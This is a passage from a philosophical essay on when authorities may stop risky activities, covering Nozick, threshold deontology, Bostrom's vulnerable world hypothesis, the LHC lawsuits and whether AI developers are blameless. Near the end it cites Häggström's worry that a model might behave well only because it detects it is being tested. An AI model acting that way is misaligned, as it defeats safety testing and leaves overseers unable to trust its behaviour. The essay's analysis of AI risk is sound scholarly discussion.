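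They could still pay the people exposed to the risk. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million and the chance of disaster is one in a million, each person would receive $10. The total would be $80 billion, which a rich government could afford. If the chance were one in a hundred, each person would receive $100,000, and the total would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

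It is doubtful that even the smaller payment would be adequate compensation. Someone who accepts money for an ordinary risk can expect that, if the worst happens, her family will survive and may be able to use the money. She can't expect that when the risk is of a catastrophe like this one. People who would have been born later also get nothing. And those who think $10 is too little can't refuse, because the rule lets the researchers go ahead without anyone's consent as long as they pay the people they expose.

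The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains why consent matters more in such cases. In this part of his book, Nozick seems to treat a right as protection against uncompensated loss. If nobody can provide adequate compensation, as when someone dies, nobody may infringe the right without consent. The researchers would need eight billion people to agree, so in practice the rule would be a ban.

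Taken alone, that argument would also count against careful driving, because a driver can't compensate a dead pedestrian either. Driving is easier to accept because there are substitutes, such as payments to families, insurance and the shared permission in Fried's pool. None of these works for the experiment. That weakens the case for allowing the experiment in return for payment, but it doesn't settle how small the chance of disaster would have to be before the researchers could go ahead.

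If the community does ban the experiment, Nozick's principle requires it to pay the researchers fairly little compensation, because most of them could do other research and so would not be disadvantaged. Their blamelessness does not entitle them to more. The factory owner may have been as careful and well-meaning as the driver with epilepsy, but only the driver can claim compensation.

### Rich people, poor people and factories

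In his doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argues that nothing like Nozick's principle could work. He objects, among other things, that the principle makes safety depend on money, because poor people, unlike rich people, often can't afford to pay their neighbours to stop doing dangerous things.

Nozick tries to deal with this in a footnote about preventive restraint, where he says that a poor community has to pay only until its members are about as badly off as the people they restrain. Rabinowitz thinks this makes the rule unfair to the people restrained instead. Under this rule, very poor people who move in next to a dangerous factory may close it without paying its rich owner, even though he was there first, because he will still be better off than they are.

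Suppose some equally poor people use charitable donations to open a factory of their own, with the same dangerous process. Better-off neighbours can close it only if they pay the owners enough to end their disadvantage. The neighbours will probably put up with the danger until the owners have made some money, and then close the factory without paying them. Rabinowitz thinks this conflicts with the ordinary belief that people's wealth doesn't affect how much danger they may impose on others.

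He also applies the problem of adding up risks to ownership. In his example, a man owns several factories that together frighten the people who live nearby, who order him to reduce the danger or close down. The owner then sells each factory to a different buyer. The total danger is the same, but no single owner now creates enough of it to justify a ban. This seems to be a serious problem for any view that judges each risky act separately.

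It is also unclear who should pay. In the epilepsy example, each resident gains by paying 60 cents, but gains more if everyone else pays and he doesn't. Nozick thinks the town may not force him to contribute. Nozick rejects the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share, arguing that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand money for it. Rabinowitz replies that preventing harm is different from giving someone an unwanted present. If a storm blows out a man's windows while he is away and can't be reached, and a neighbour boards them up, it is more plausible that she may make him pay her costs than that the person who threw the book may demand money.

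Rabinowitz adds that Nozick's principle would let anyone forbid any act that frightened them by putting them at risk of death, as long as they compensated the people they stopped. He considers this untenable, although he expects that the cost and the fear of retaliation would discourage people from doing it often.

Rabinowitz also proposes an arrangement that Nozick left out, in which people pay everyone they expose to a risk and pay again if they injure someone. Workers in dangerous jobs may receive both higher wages and compensation for injuries, and Rabinowitz thinks paying for both is fairer than paying for exposure alone. But in the workshop example, the owner would pay about $20,000 a year for $10,000 worth of injuries. The double payment makes more sense if the money for exposure covers only the neighbours' worry.

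Rabinowitz's own solution is public rules that cover everyone's risks together, perhaps with democratic procedures to decide who makes the rules. That would solve the puzzle about the factories, because a rule could limit the total danger however many owners there were. But it would require giving up Nozick's claim that a state has only those powers that individuals could have exercised without it.

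### The complaint that risk justifies too much

Rabinowitz wants public authorities to have more power over risk than Nozick gives them, but Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks Nozick gives them too much. Warren develops a complaint by the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who said that if fear of risky activities can justify force, it can justify any tyranny.

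Nozick imagines a private protection agency that grows into a state. He holds that the agency may stop people from using methods of private justice that it knows are unreliable or doesn't know enough about. Warren objects that this would permit force against unknown risks in very many cases. The objection matters for new technologies because ignorance is often the main reason for concern about them, and an authority that could ban whatever it didn't understand could ban nearly anything new.

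Warren doesn't think compensation solves the problem. He doubts there is a fair price when the two sides haven't agreed on one, and he objects that Nozick treats an offer as sufficient even if the person refuses it. Courts do put a price on injuries without the victim's agreement, but Warren quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who thinks such payments only try to repair a wrong and can't make it permissible.

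Warren would allow force against *aggressive actions*. A homeowner may resist an armed robber trying to get in, but nobody may break up a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely. Warren admits that this would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, which is a large gap. He thinks it would be all right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but a careful scientist with good evidence that her experiment is safe isn't attacking anyone.

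### A right against risk itself

Compensating people for being put at risk makes sense only if the risk itself does something to them, whether or not it leads to harm. Nozick suggests that it may frighten them. But a woman subjected to Russian roulette in her sleep would have a serious complaint even if the gun didn't fire and she never found out.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains this without appealing to fear. He cites Joseph Raz's view that autonomy requires a variety of options. In a 2018 review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* on the legal website Jotwell, Kenneth Simons explains that Oberdiek compares risk to a trap. Even if nobody falls in, people can no longer safely step there. Similarly, a drunk driver takes away some of the safe options of people nearby, whether or not they notice him.

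Oberdiek also replaces the cutoff with a test that permits a risk if nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing it, given how the principle would burden and benefit each person. This is the kind of theory Nozick was looking for, because it doesn't rely on probability alone. A neighbour could hardly object to a rule that lets everyone make toast, but she could object to one that lets people play Russian roulette on her for fun, however many chambers the gun had.

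Smith's examples show why this is an improvement. Suppose the cutoff is a one-in-500,000 chance of death. A man chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, which is below the cutoff, yet it seems clear that others may use force to stop him. Smith also doubts Nozick's suggestion that it matters whether an activity is normal. Making toast would be just as innocent if few people owned toasters, and Russian roulette would be no better if it were a treasured custom.

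The philosopher David McCarthy avoids cutoffs by holding that every risk, however small, infringes a right, although a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting a slice of toast would be reason enough. Smith proposes measuring some risks by how normal it would be for harm to follow, instead of how probable.

Oberdiek's appeal to autonomy is less convincing than his test. Simons imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. The sponge doesn't make any of the patient's choices more dangerous than another, so his complaint is surely that he might die. An earlier review on Jotwell (2013) also objects that risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically. But one could drop the appeal to autonomy and keep the test, because people have good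 reason to reject rules that put them in danger, whatever happens to their options.

The test works less well when a risk is spread over many people. Smith discusses McCarthy's example of a man who can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond would expose one neighbour to a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. Using the river would expose each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance that at least one of them would be harmed is almost two in three. Using the river seems clearly worse, but the neighbour by the pond has a much stronger objection than anyone downstream, so a test that compares people one at a time seems to imply that the man should choose the river. The experiment that might kill everyone raises the same difficulty, because no single person faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

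## The view that the size of the danger can justify interference

The experiment that might kill everyone imposes only a tiny risk on each person, but those risks add up to 8,000 expected deaths. On the last of the five views, this total is what matters. An authority may stop the researchers if doing so prevents far more harm than it causes, even if they are careful and well-meaning and have kept all their rights.

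### Rights that give way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes *threshold deontology*, the view that people must respect rights unless the consequences of doing so would be bad enough. On this view, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps may do so to save a thousand people from a hidden nuclear bomb. Immanuel Kant was stricter and endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes, but few philosophers today go that far.

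The threshold could be the same for every right, or higher for more important rights. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) illustrate the second option in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* with the runaway trolley. Diverting it onto the workman might be permissible if that saves at least three people. Pushing him in front of it, so that his body stops it, might be permissible only if that saves at least a hundred, because the right not to be killed as a means is stronger.

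They also think there is a range in which a person may infringe a right but doesn't have to. If the minimum is three people and the range extends to five times that, someone at the switch may divert the trolley to save between three and fifteen people, and must divert it to save more. Frowe thinks that people with a lesser-evil justification are almost always required to act on it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons on each side can be too different to balance exactly. Someone torn between law and philosophy won't necessarily choose law because the salary goes up slightly, and saving a sixth person doesn't necessarily settle whether to kill the workman. If they are right, a passer-by who could stop a dangerous experiment might be free to leave it alone. A regulator probably has less freedom, because protecting people is its job.

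Thresholds seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why torture should become permissible at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000. That alone isn't a strong objection, because nobody can say exactly how fast a driver has to go to be reckless either. Larry Alexander's version is more troubling. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to force one more person into danger, so that killing an innocent person would save enough lives to be justified.

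Most philosophers who believe in rights want to allow that the number of people harmed matters, although they disagree about how. One could avoid thresholds by denying that harms to different people add up, on the grounds that nobody suffers the total. But then five deaths would be no worse than one, and there would be no reason to divert a trolley from five people towards one.

### A rule with numbers

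One way to state the lesser-evil view is as a rule:

*Interference is permissible only if the expected harm it averts is at least some multiple of the harm it does to people who have kept their rights.*

In symbols, the condition is *p* × *N* ≥ *k* × *h*. Here *p* is how much the interference reduces the probability of disaster, *N* is the number of deaths the disaster would cause, *k* is the multiple, and *h* is the harm the interference does, counting a death as 1.

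Suppose the multiple is ten, and consider three things that an authority might do to the blameless owner of a dangerous plant. A month's shutdown does him 0.001 units of harm, closing the plant for good does 0.1, and killing him does 1. The authority then needs to avert 0.01, 1 and 10 expected deaths respectively. If each measure would remove the danger completely, the harshest one the rule allows is as follows:

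| Chance of disaster | One life at stake | 1,000 lives at stake | A billion lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Permanent closure | Killing the owner | Killing the owner |
| 1 in 10 | A month's shutdown | Killing the owner | Killing the owner |
| 1 in 1,000 | Nothing | Permanent closure | Killing the owner |
| 1 in a million | Nothing | Nothing | Killing the owner |
| 1 in a billion | Nothing | Nothing | Permanent closure |

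The rule gives sensible answers when one life is at stake. Even if the death is certain, the authority may close the plant but may not kill the owner, since that would be killing one person to save another. But when a billion lives are at stake, the rule permits the authority to kill him over a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, although he would almost certainly never have hurt anyone.

These are upper limits, and the harm must still be necessary, so the authority may not kill the owner if it can close the plant instead. Raising the multiple for killing would not help someone who still finds the result intolerable, because a big enough disaster will exceed any multiple. Even if the multiple were a million, the rule would allow killing the owner over a one-in-1,000 chance of a billion deaths. He would have even less protection if he were partly liable, as Bazargan thinks careful risk-takers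 are, because only the harm beyond his liability would need this justification.

It is also unclear whether one can multiply rights by probabilities in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mining company whose blast might knock a man into the path of a trolley, killing him but saving five others. If pushing him would be wrong, it is hard to say how small the chance of killing him has to be before the company may set off the blast. Philosophers who believe in rights have only recently begun to work on such questions. *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* points out that standard decision theory requires people always to choose the best option, whereas choosing the lesser evil is often permitted but not required. An official therefore may not be able to tell from the expected deaths alone whether she has to act.

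### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to technology as a whole. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

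His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban physics research, but others would rediscover the method. It could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long, somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

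Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold because he thinks harm on that scale might outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

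Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- *Easy nukes*: mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can devastate civilisation.
- *Safe first strike*: powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology, for example because whoever attacks first will survive.
- *Worse global warming*: a great many people have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.
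- *Surprising strangelets*: a technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead with it after an ordinary amount of checking.

The danger comes mainly from people with terrible aims in only the first case. In the last, the people who cause the disaster may be as blameless as the careful driver. Bostrom's real example is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Scientists had predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that they got that calculation right.

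### Policing everybody

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development to protect a vulnerable world would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to slow the most dangerous kinds and speed up protective ones. Making people kinder wouldn't help much if one person could cause mass destruction. He thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing to prevent individuals from doing this, and strong global governance to restrain states.

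To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. If the system detects something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the person or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

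Without such a system, a frightened government might lock people up in advance. Bostrom mentions a policy of detaining anyone who seems, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter would have strong public support after a few cities had been destroyed. He is predicting this, not recommending it, and he adds that it might be enough to keep suspects away from dangerous equipment or to make only them wear tags.

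The rule would easily allow the detentions. If each suspect has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, detaining one averts 10,000 expected deaths. Even if a long detention were as bad as a death, a multiple of ten would require it to avert only ten deaths. Many of the hundred innocent people may have done nothing more than resemble a plotter, so they are not even careful risk-takers. Detaining them is a much more extreme use of the lesser-evil view than closing a plant whose owner at least controls the source of the danger.

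Bostrom admits that these powers could do great harm. A despot could use surveillance to prevent a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress people who live or think differently. People who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If people with a bad enough ideology took it over, they might permanently prevent anyone from trying an alternative.

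Bostrom's main reply is that waiting for a clear threat before building such a system would be safer, but might leave too little time. The system would take many years to build, and the world might have only days or hours between a dangerous discovery and its use. States could instead build it early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom quotes the worry that it would then be hard to dismantle, and would remain available to any later government that wanted to abuse it. He suggests requiring permission from several independent groups before anyone could use it, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times could make tyranny less likely, by taking the place of a worse one that a government might rush through in a crisis.

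The last argument depends on a prediction about what governments would otherwise do, and a system built in calm times could make a later crisis more dangerous. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

The lesser-evil rule can account for these worries if it counts all the harm that interference might do. Fifteen percent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion. If surveillance reduced the chance of that many people dying by one percentage point, it would avert 12 million expected deaths. But if it also raised the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by one percentage point, everyone alive and everyone born later would be at risk of living under it. The size of the danger would then no longer be a clear argument for surveillance, because both choices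 could lead to disaster. Bostrom thinks his hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't say whether that reason outweighs the others. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as checking the staff of certain biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

### Threats that are almost certainly false

If a big enough disaster can justify interference however unlikely it is, people can justify almost anything by making up big enough disasters. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain that he is lying. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, refusing leads to 1,000 expected deaths.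 If you think the chance is smaller, he can threaten more people.

A business rival could use the same trick against the plant owner. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* argues that people should take even unlikely dangers seriously if the possible disaster is big enough. It considers the objection that this principle would forbid nearly everything, and replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that doing nothing is also a choice, and that rough and disputed expert estimates are often all that anyone has.

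That answer won't help if the claimed probability really is tiny. One could ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a billion, but then someone could split a large risk into parts that each fall below it, as Rabinowitz's factory owner does. It seems better to consider both the size of an estimate and the evidence for it. The best-known attempt to stop an experiment for fear it would destroy the Earth shows how difficult this can be.

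### The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, a European research organisation, built and runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies. In March 2008, before the collider started operating, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop it. They claimed that the collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a *strangelet*, a lump of unusual matter that would convert everything around it into more of the same; by creating a small black hole that would swallow the planet; or by starting a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole.

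CERN had already studied the risks. A 2003 safety report relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) updated that report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* and gave another reason for confidence. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the collider can produce. The review concluded that such collisions can't be dangerous, since those bodies still exist.

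The comparison isn't perfect, because whatever a cosmic ray creates usually moves very fast and might fly straight out of the Earth. A head-on collision between two particles in a machine could create something slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this problem by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago.

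*The Black Hole Case (2009)*, a legal study of the dispute, criticises how CERN used this work. Giddings and Mangano's argument ultimately depended on eight particular white dwarfs, but the safety report's conclusion was stronger and less qualified. A CERN committee then called the report's work "proof" that the collider was safe. Mangano was also one of the report's five authors, and the safety group relied on the paper before other scientists had seen it. The report was therefore not an independent check on the paper, though none of this shows that the physics was wrong.

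The courts never decided whether the collider was safe. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered only whether it had the power to hear the case. The plaintiffs relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, but this was less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and the country had no vote on CERN's council. The court held that the American involvement wasn't a major federal action and dismissed the case. It also rejected an appeal to Europe's precautionary principle, because the principle was not part of American law. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but said that the environmental law wasn't meant to bring it into federal court.

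Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to sue. A plaintiff has to show a credible threat of harm, and the court thought he had shown only a speculative fear. It added that even a ruling in his favour would make no difference, because the American government didn't control CERN and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

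These were reasonable applications of American law, but someone still has to judge the scientific arguments beforehand, because no court could examine the catastrophe after the world had ended.

### How far to trust a tiny probability

Physicists haven't published a probability that the collider will create a dangerous black hole, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*, Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that it was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. If that is right, the danger is far too small to matter, even with everyone's life at stake. But the probability that Mangano made a mistake is much higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

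Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters. When a safety report gives a probability of disaster, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To find the actual probability, one also has to consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X stands for the disaster happening and A for the argument being sound. P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it isn't.

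Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The calculation is then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so lowering that figure further would hardly change the result.

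An error rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Mistakes can be in the calculations, in the model of the particular situation, as with Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

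The safety case for an earlier American collider also contained a mistake. An influential analysis put the risk that the collider would create a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to study the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at an even lower limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year.

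The main difficulty with the formula is that nobody knows how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider when the world had 6.5 billion people. If 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a chance without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

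A physicist could reply that 0.15 percent is an absurdly high figure for the end of the world, even if someone has made an error about white dwarfs. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the collider would cause less than a thousandth of an expected death. The formula doesn't establish which figure is right. It shows only that people should not take 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value, and that critics also need to justify any number they replace it with.

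Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. The same answer applies to the mugger, as long as we have no more reason to think that refusing him will kill a trillion people than that giving in will. It doesn't apply to the strangelet, because physicists had described how one might form and spread.

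They also explain how to make a safety case more reliable. One way is to use several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't ruin the rest. Giddings and Mangano, for example, argued that small black holes would evaporate; that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, so the Earth would trap those made by cosmic rays; and that even uncharged ones would have destroyed dense stars. Another way is to have one team try to assess the risk objectively and a second, acting as devil's advocates, try to show that the experiment is dangerous, with each criticising the other's work.

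### How likely is likely enough, and who has to show it

How probable a catastrophe must be to justify interference depends on how many people might die, how much the interference would harm those it stops, how reliable the estimate is, and whether waiting would allow a better one. Bostrom imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 percent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten years of study would settle the matter. A temporary ban would then be much easier to justify than a permanent one. If more study would reveal nothing, the authority would have to decide on the evidence it had.

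People will often disagree about these things, so it matters who has the burden of proof. The American courts put it on Sancho and Wagner. That protects people from having to answer every frightening story, but it works badly for a disaster that would leave nobody alive to report it. The opposite rule, that nobody may do anything until they have proved it safe, would stop nearly all new research, because no safety argument is certain to be sound. It would also let an authority ban whatever it didn't understand, which is the power Warren worried about.

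A better arrangement would divide the burden of proof. Critics would first have to describe a plausible way for the disaster to happen, in enough detail for other experts to examine. The people who want to go ahead would then have to show that the risk is acceptable, because they know the most about their work, get much of the benefit, and are putting others at risk without their agreement. An independent panel should judge the evidence, partly because if many people each decide for themselves whether to interfere, whoever overestimates the danger most is likely to do so.

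Harsher measures should shift the burden of proof back to the authority. If blameless researchers can't answer a serious objection, it seems fair to make them open their records, pay for an outside review or wait six months. But before an authority imprisons them or destroys their laboratory, it should have to show that the danger is real and that nothing milder would work. By this standard, CERN should have had to defend its safety report before people who hadn't helped to write it, and perhaps postpone the first collisions until those people had finished their review. But Sancho and Wagner would not have been entitled to a permanent ban just because CERN's physicists might have made a mistake.

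## Whether AI developers are blameless

The five views disagree most about people who aren't culpable, so it matters whether AI developers are among them. The physicists at CERN thought there was practically no chance that their collider would destroy the Earth, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that what these companies are doing is morally impermissible.

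### A taxi driver and a rising bridge

Häggström, a mathematician, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who was then about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Both hope to do people some good but risk a far greater harm.

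Häggström lists three differences between Altman's case and the taxi driver's. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. The possible benefit and harm are both much greater, since a useful model is worth more than five minutes and eight billion people might die rather than four people. Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask for permission. Häggström thinks all three give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

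The lack of permission clearly does. An unknown probability is less clear, because it could turn out to be far below 1 percent. The higher stakes could count either way, as some invented figures show. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death reduces each one's life expectancy by almost five months, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. But if advanced AI would give everyone five extra years, someone with 40 years left who cared only about her own life expectancy could accept a risk of up to one in nine.

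That calculation compares building AI with not building it, but developers can also choose how fast to go. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a year's delay would halve it. Waiting would then save the average person more than two years of life. The roughly 60 million people who died during that year would miss their five extra years, an average loss of about two weeks per person across the whole population. The benefits of AI could therefore justify building it without justifying the speed at which developers build it.

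Häggström grants that nobody can avoid risk altogether. Even crossing a street might set off a chain of events that leads to a world war, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't think this is enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he points out that if every new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

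He also accepts that developers can't be required to get everyone's consent, because a single refusal would then stop any large project. Instead, he wants democratic approval from voters who understand the risk.

Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything. He doubts their safety tests can show this. No set of tests covers every situation, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

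OpenAI released GPT-5 and humanity survived, but the release could still have been reckless, just as a taxi driver who attempts a jump in his cab is reckless even if he lands safely.

### What the developers know

Even if the companies' work is impermissible, their leaders may not be culpable. Culpability depends partly on what they know, and Häggström shows that they know about the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. He, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement on extinction risk that year.

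They have not become less worried since. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In September Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger thinks current risks are low and that the estimate is for a future without proper safeguards.

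Since company leaders can't plead ignorance, they must argue that they have a good reason to take the risk, or that something makes them less to blame for taking it. Häggström mentions several reasons they might give and rightly remarks that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it, but some of the reasons deserve a closer look.

### Experts disagree

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, finds little consensus about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some pessimists expect human extinction by default. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, while David Thorstad doubts that the risk is nearly that high. Sceptics can point out that people design AI systems and so have some control over how they turn out, and that causing a catastrophe would be bad for business.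 A developer who has studied the arguments and honestly concludes that the risk is negligible is blameless, like the careful driver.

Disagreement among experts doesn't excuse a developer who personally thinks the risk is 10 percent, and it does little to excuse one who is undecided. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or one in a million, her overall estimate should be about 5 percent. To get anywhere near one in a million, she would have to be about 99.999 percent sure that the pessimists were wrong. Bales and colleagues were writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, and a sceptic who relied on the evidence from that time without looking at what has happened since would be negligent.

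Reasonable disagreement can therefore remove blame from a well-informed sceptic, but not from many others. Even the sceptic remains responsible in the thin sense.

### Someone less careful would build it

Altman said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. If a dangerous model will exist whatever one company does, the company may seem to add nothing to the danger by building it. And if a careless rival would build it instead, refusing might even make things worse.

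Hardly anyone would accept the first argument from a hired killer who says that his client would have found somebody else. The second is more serious. If the other killer would also have murdered the victim's family, taking the job in order to spare them begins to look like a lesser evil. But a company that enters a race doesn't necessarily take anyone's place. Suppose a careful company's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a careless company's has a 10 percent chance, and the two risks are independent:

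| Who builds the model | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The careless company only | 10% |
| The careful company only | 5% |
| Both | 14.5% |
| Both, if the careful company's example halves its rival's risk | 9.75% |

A careful company makes the world safer if it replaces a careless one, but not if it merely joins it in the industry. So far, joining seems to have been more common. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. None of these companies put an older one out of business. Each may have believed that it would be the most careful, but at most one can have been right.

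A company that keeps a worse one from building the model is justified, and therefore blameless. If its leaders reasonably but wrongly believe it is doing this, they are blameless but still responsible in the thin sense. A company that is no more careful than its rivals, and says only that someone else would have built the model anyway, has no better defence than a hired killer who says the same about the killing.

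### The pressure of a race

Competition could make developers less to blame even if it doesn't justify what they do. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and investors to a faster one, and may delay the dangerous model by only a few months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. He adds that some ways for companies to coordinate a slowdown are legally difficult and would need government support.

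However, executives mainly stand to lose money. Even a father whose son has been kidnapped would not usually have a legal defence if he killed someone to save him, so fear of losing market share can't excuse much. Häggström compares racing companies to people who always defect in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate, and he calls this behaviour antisocial.

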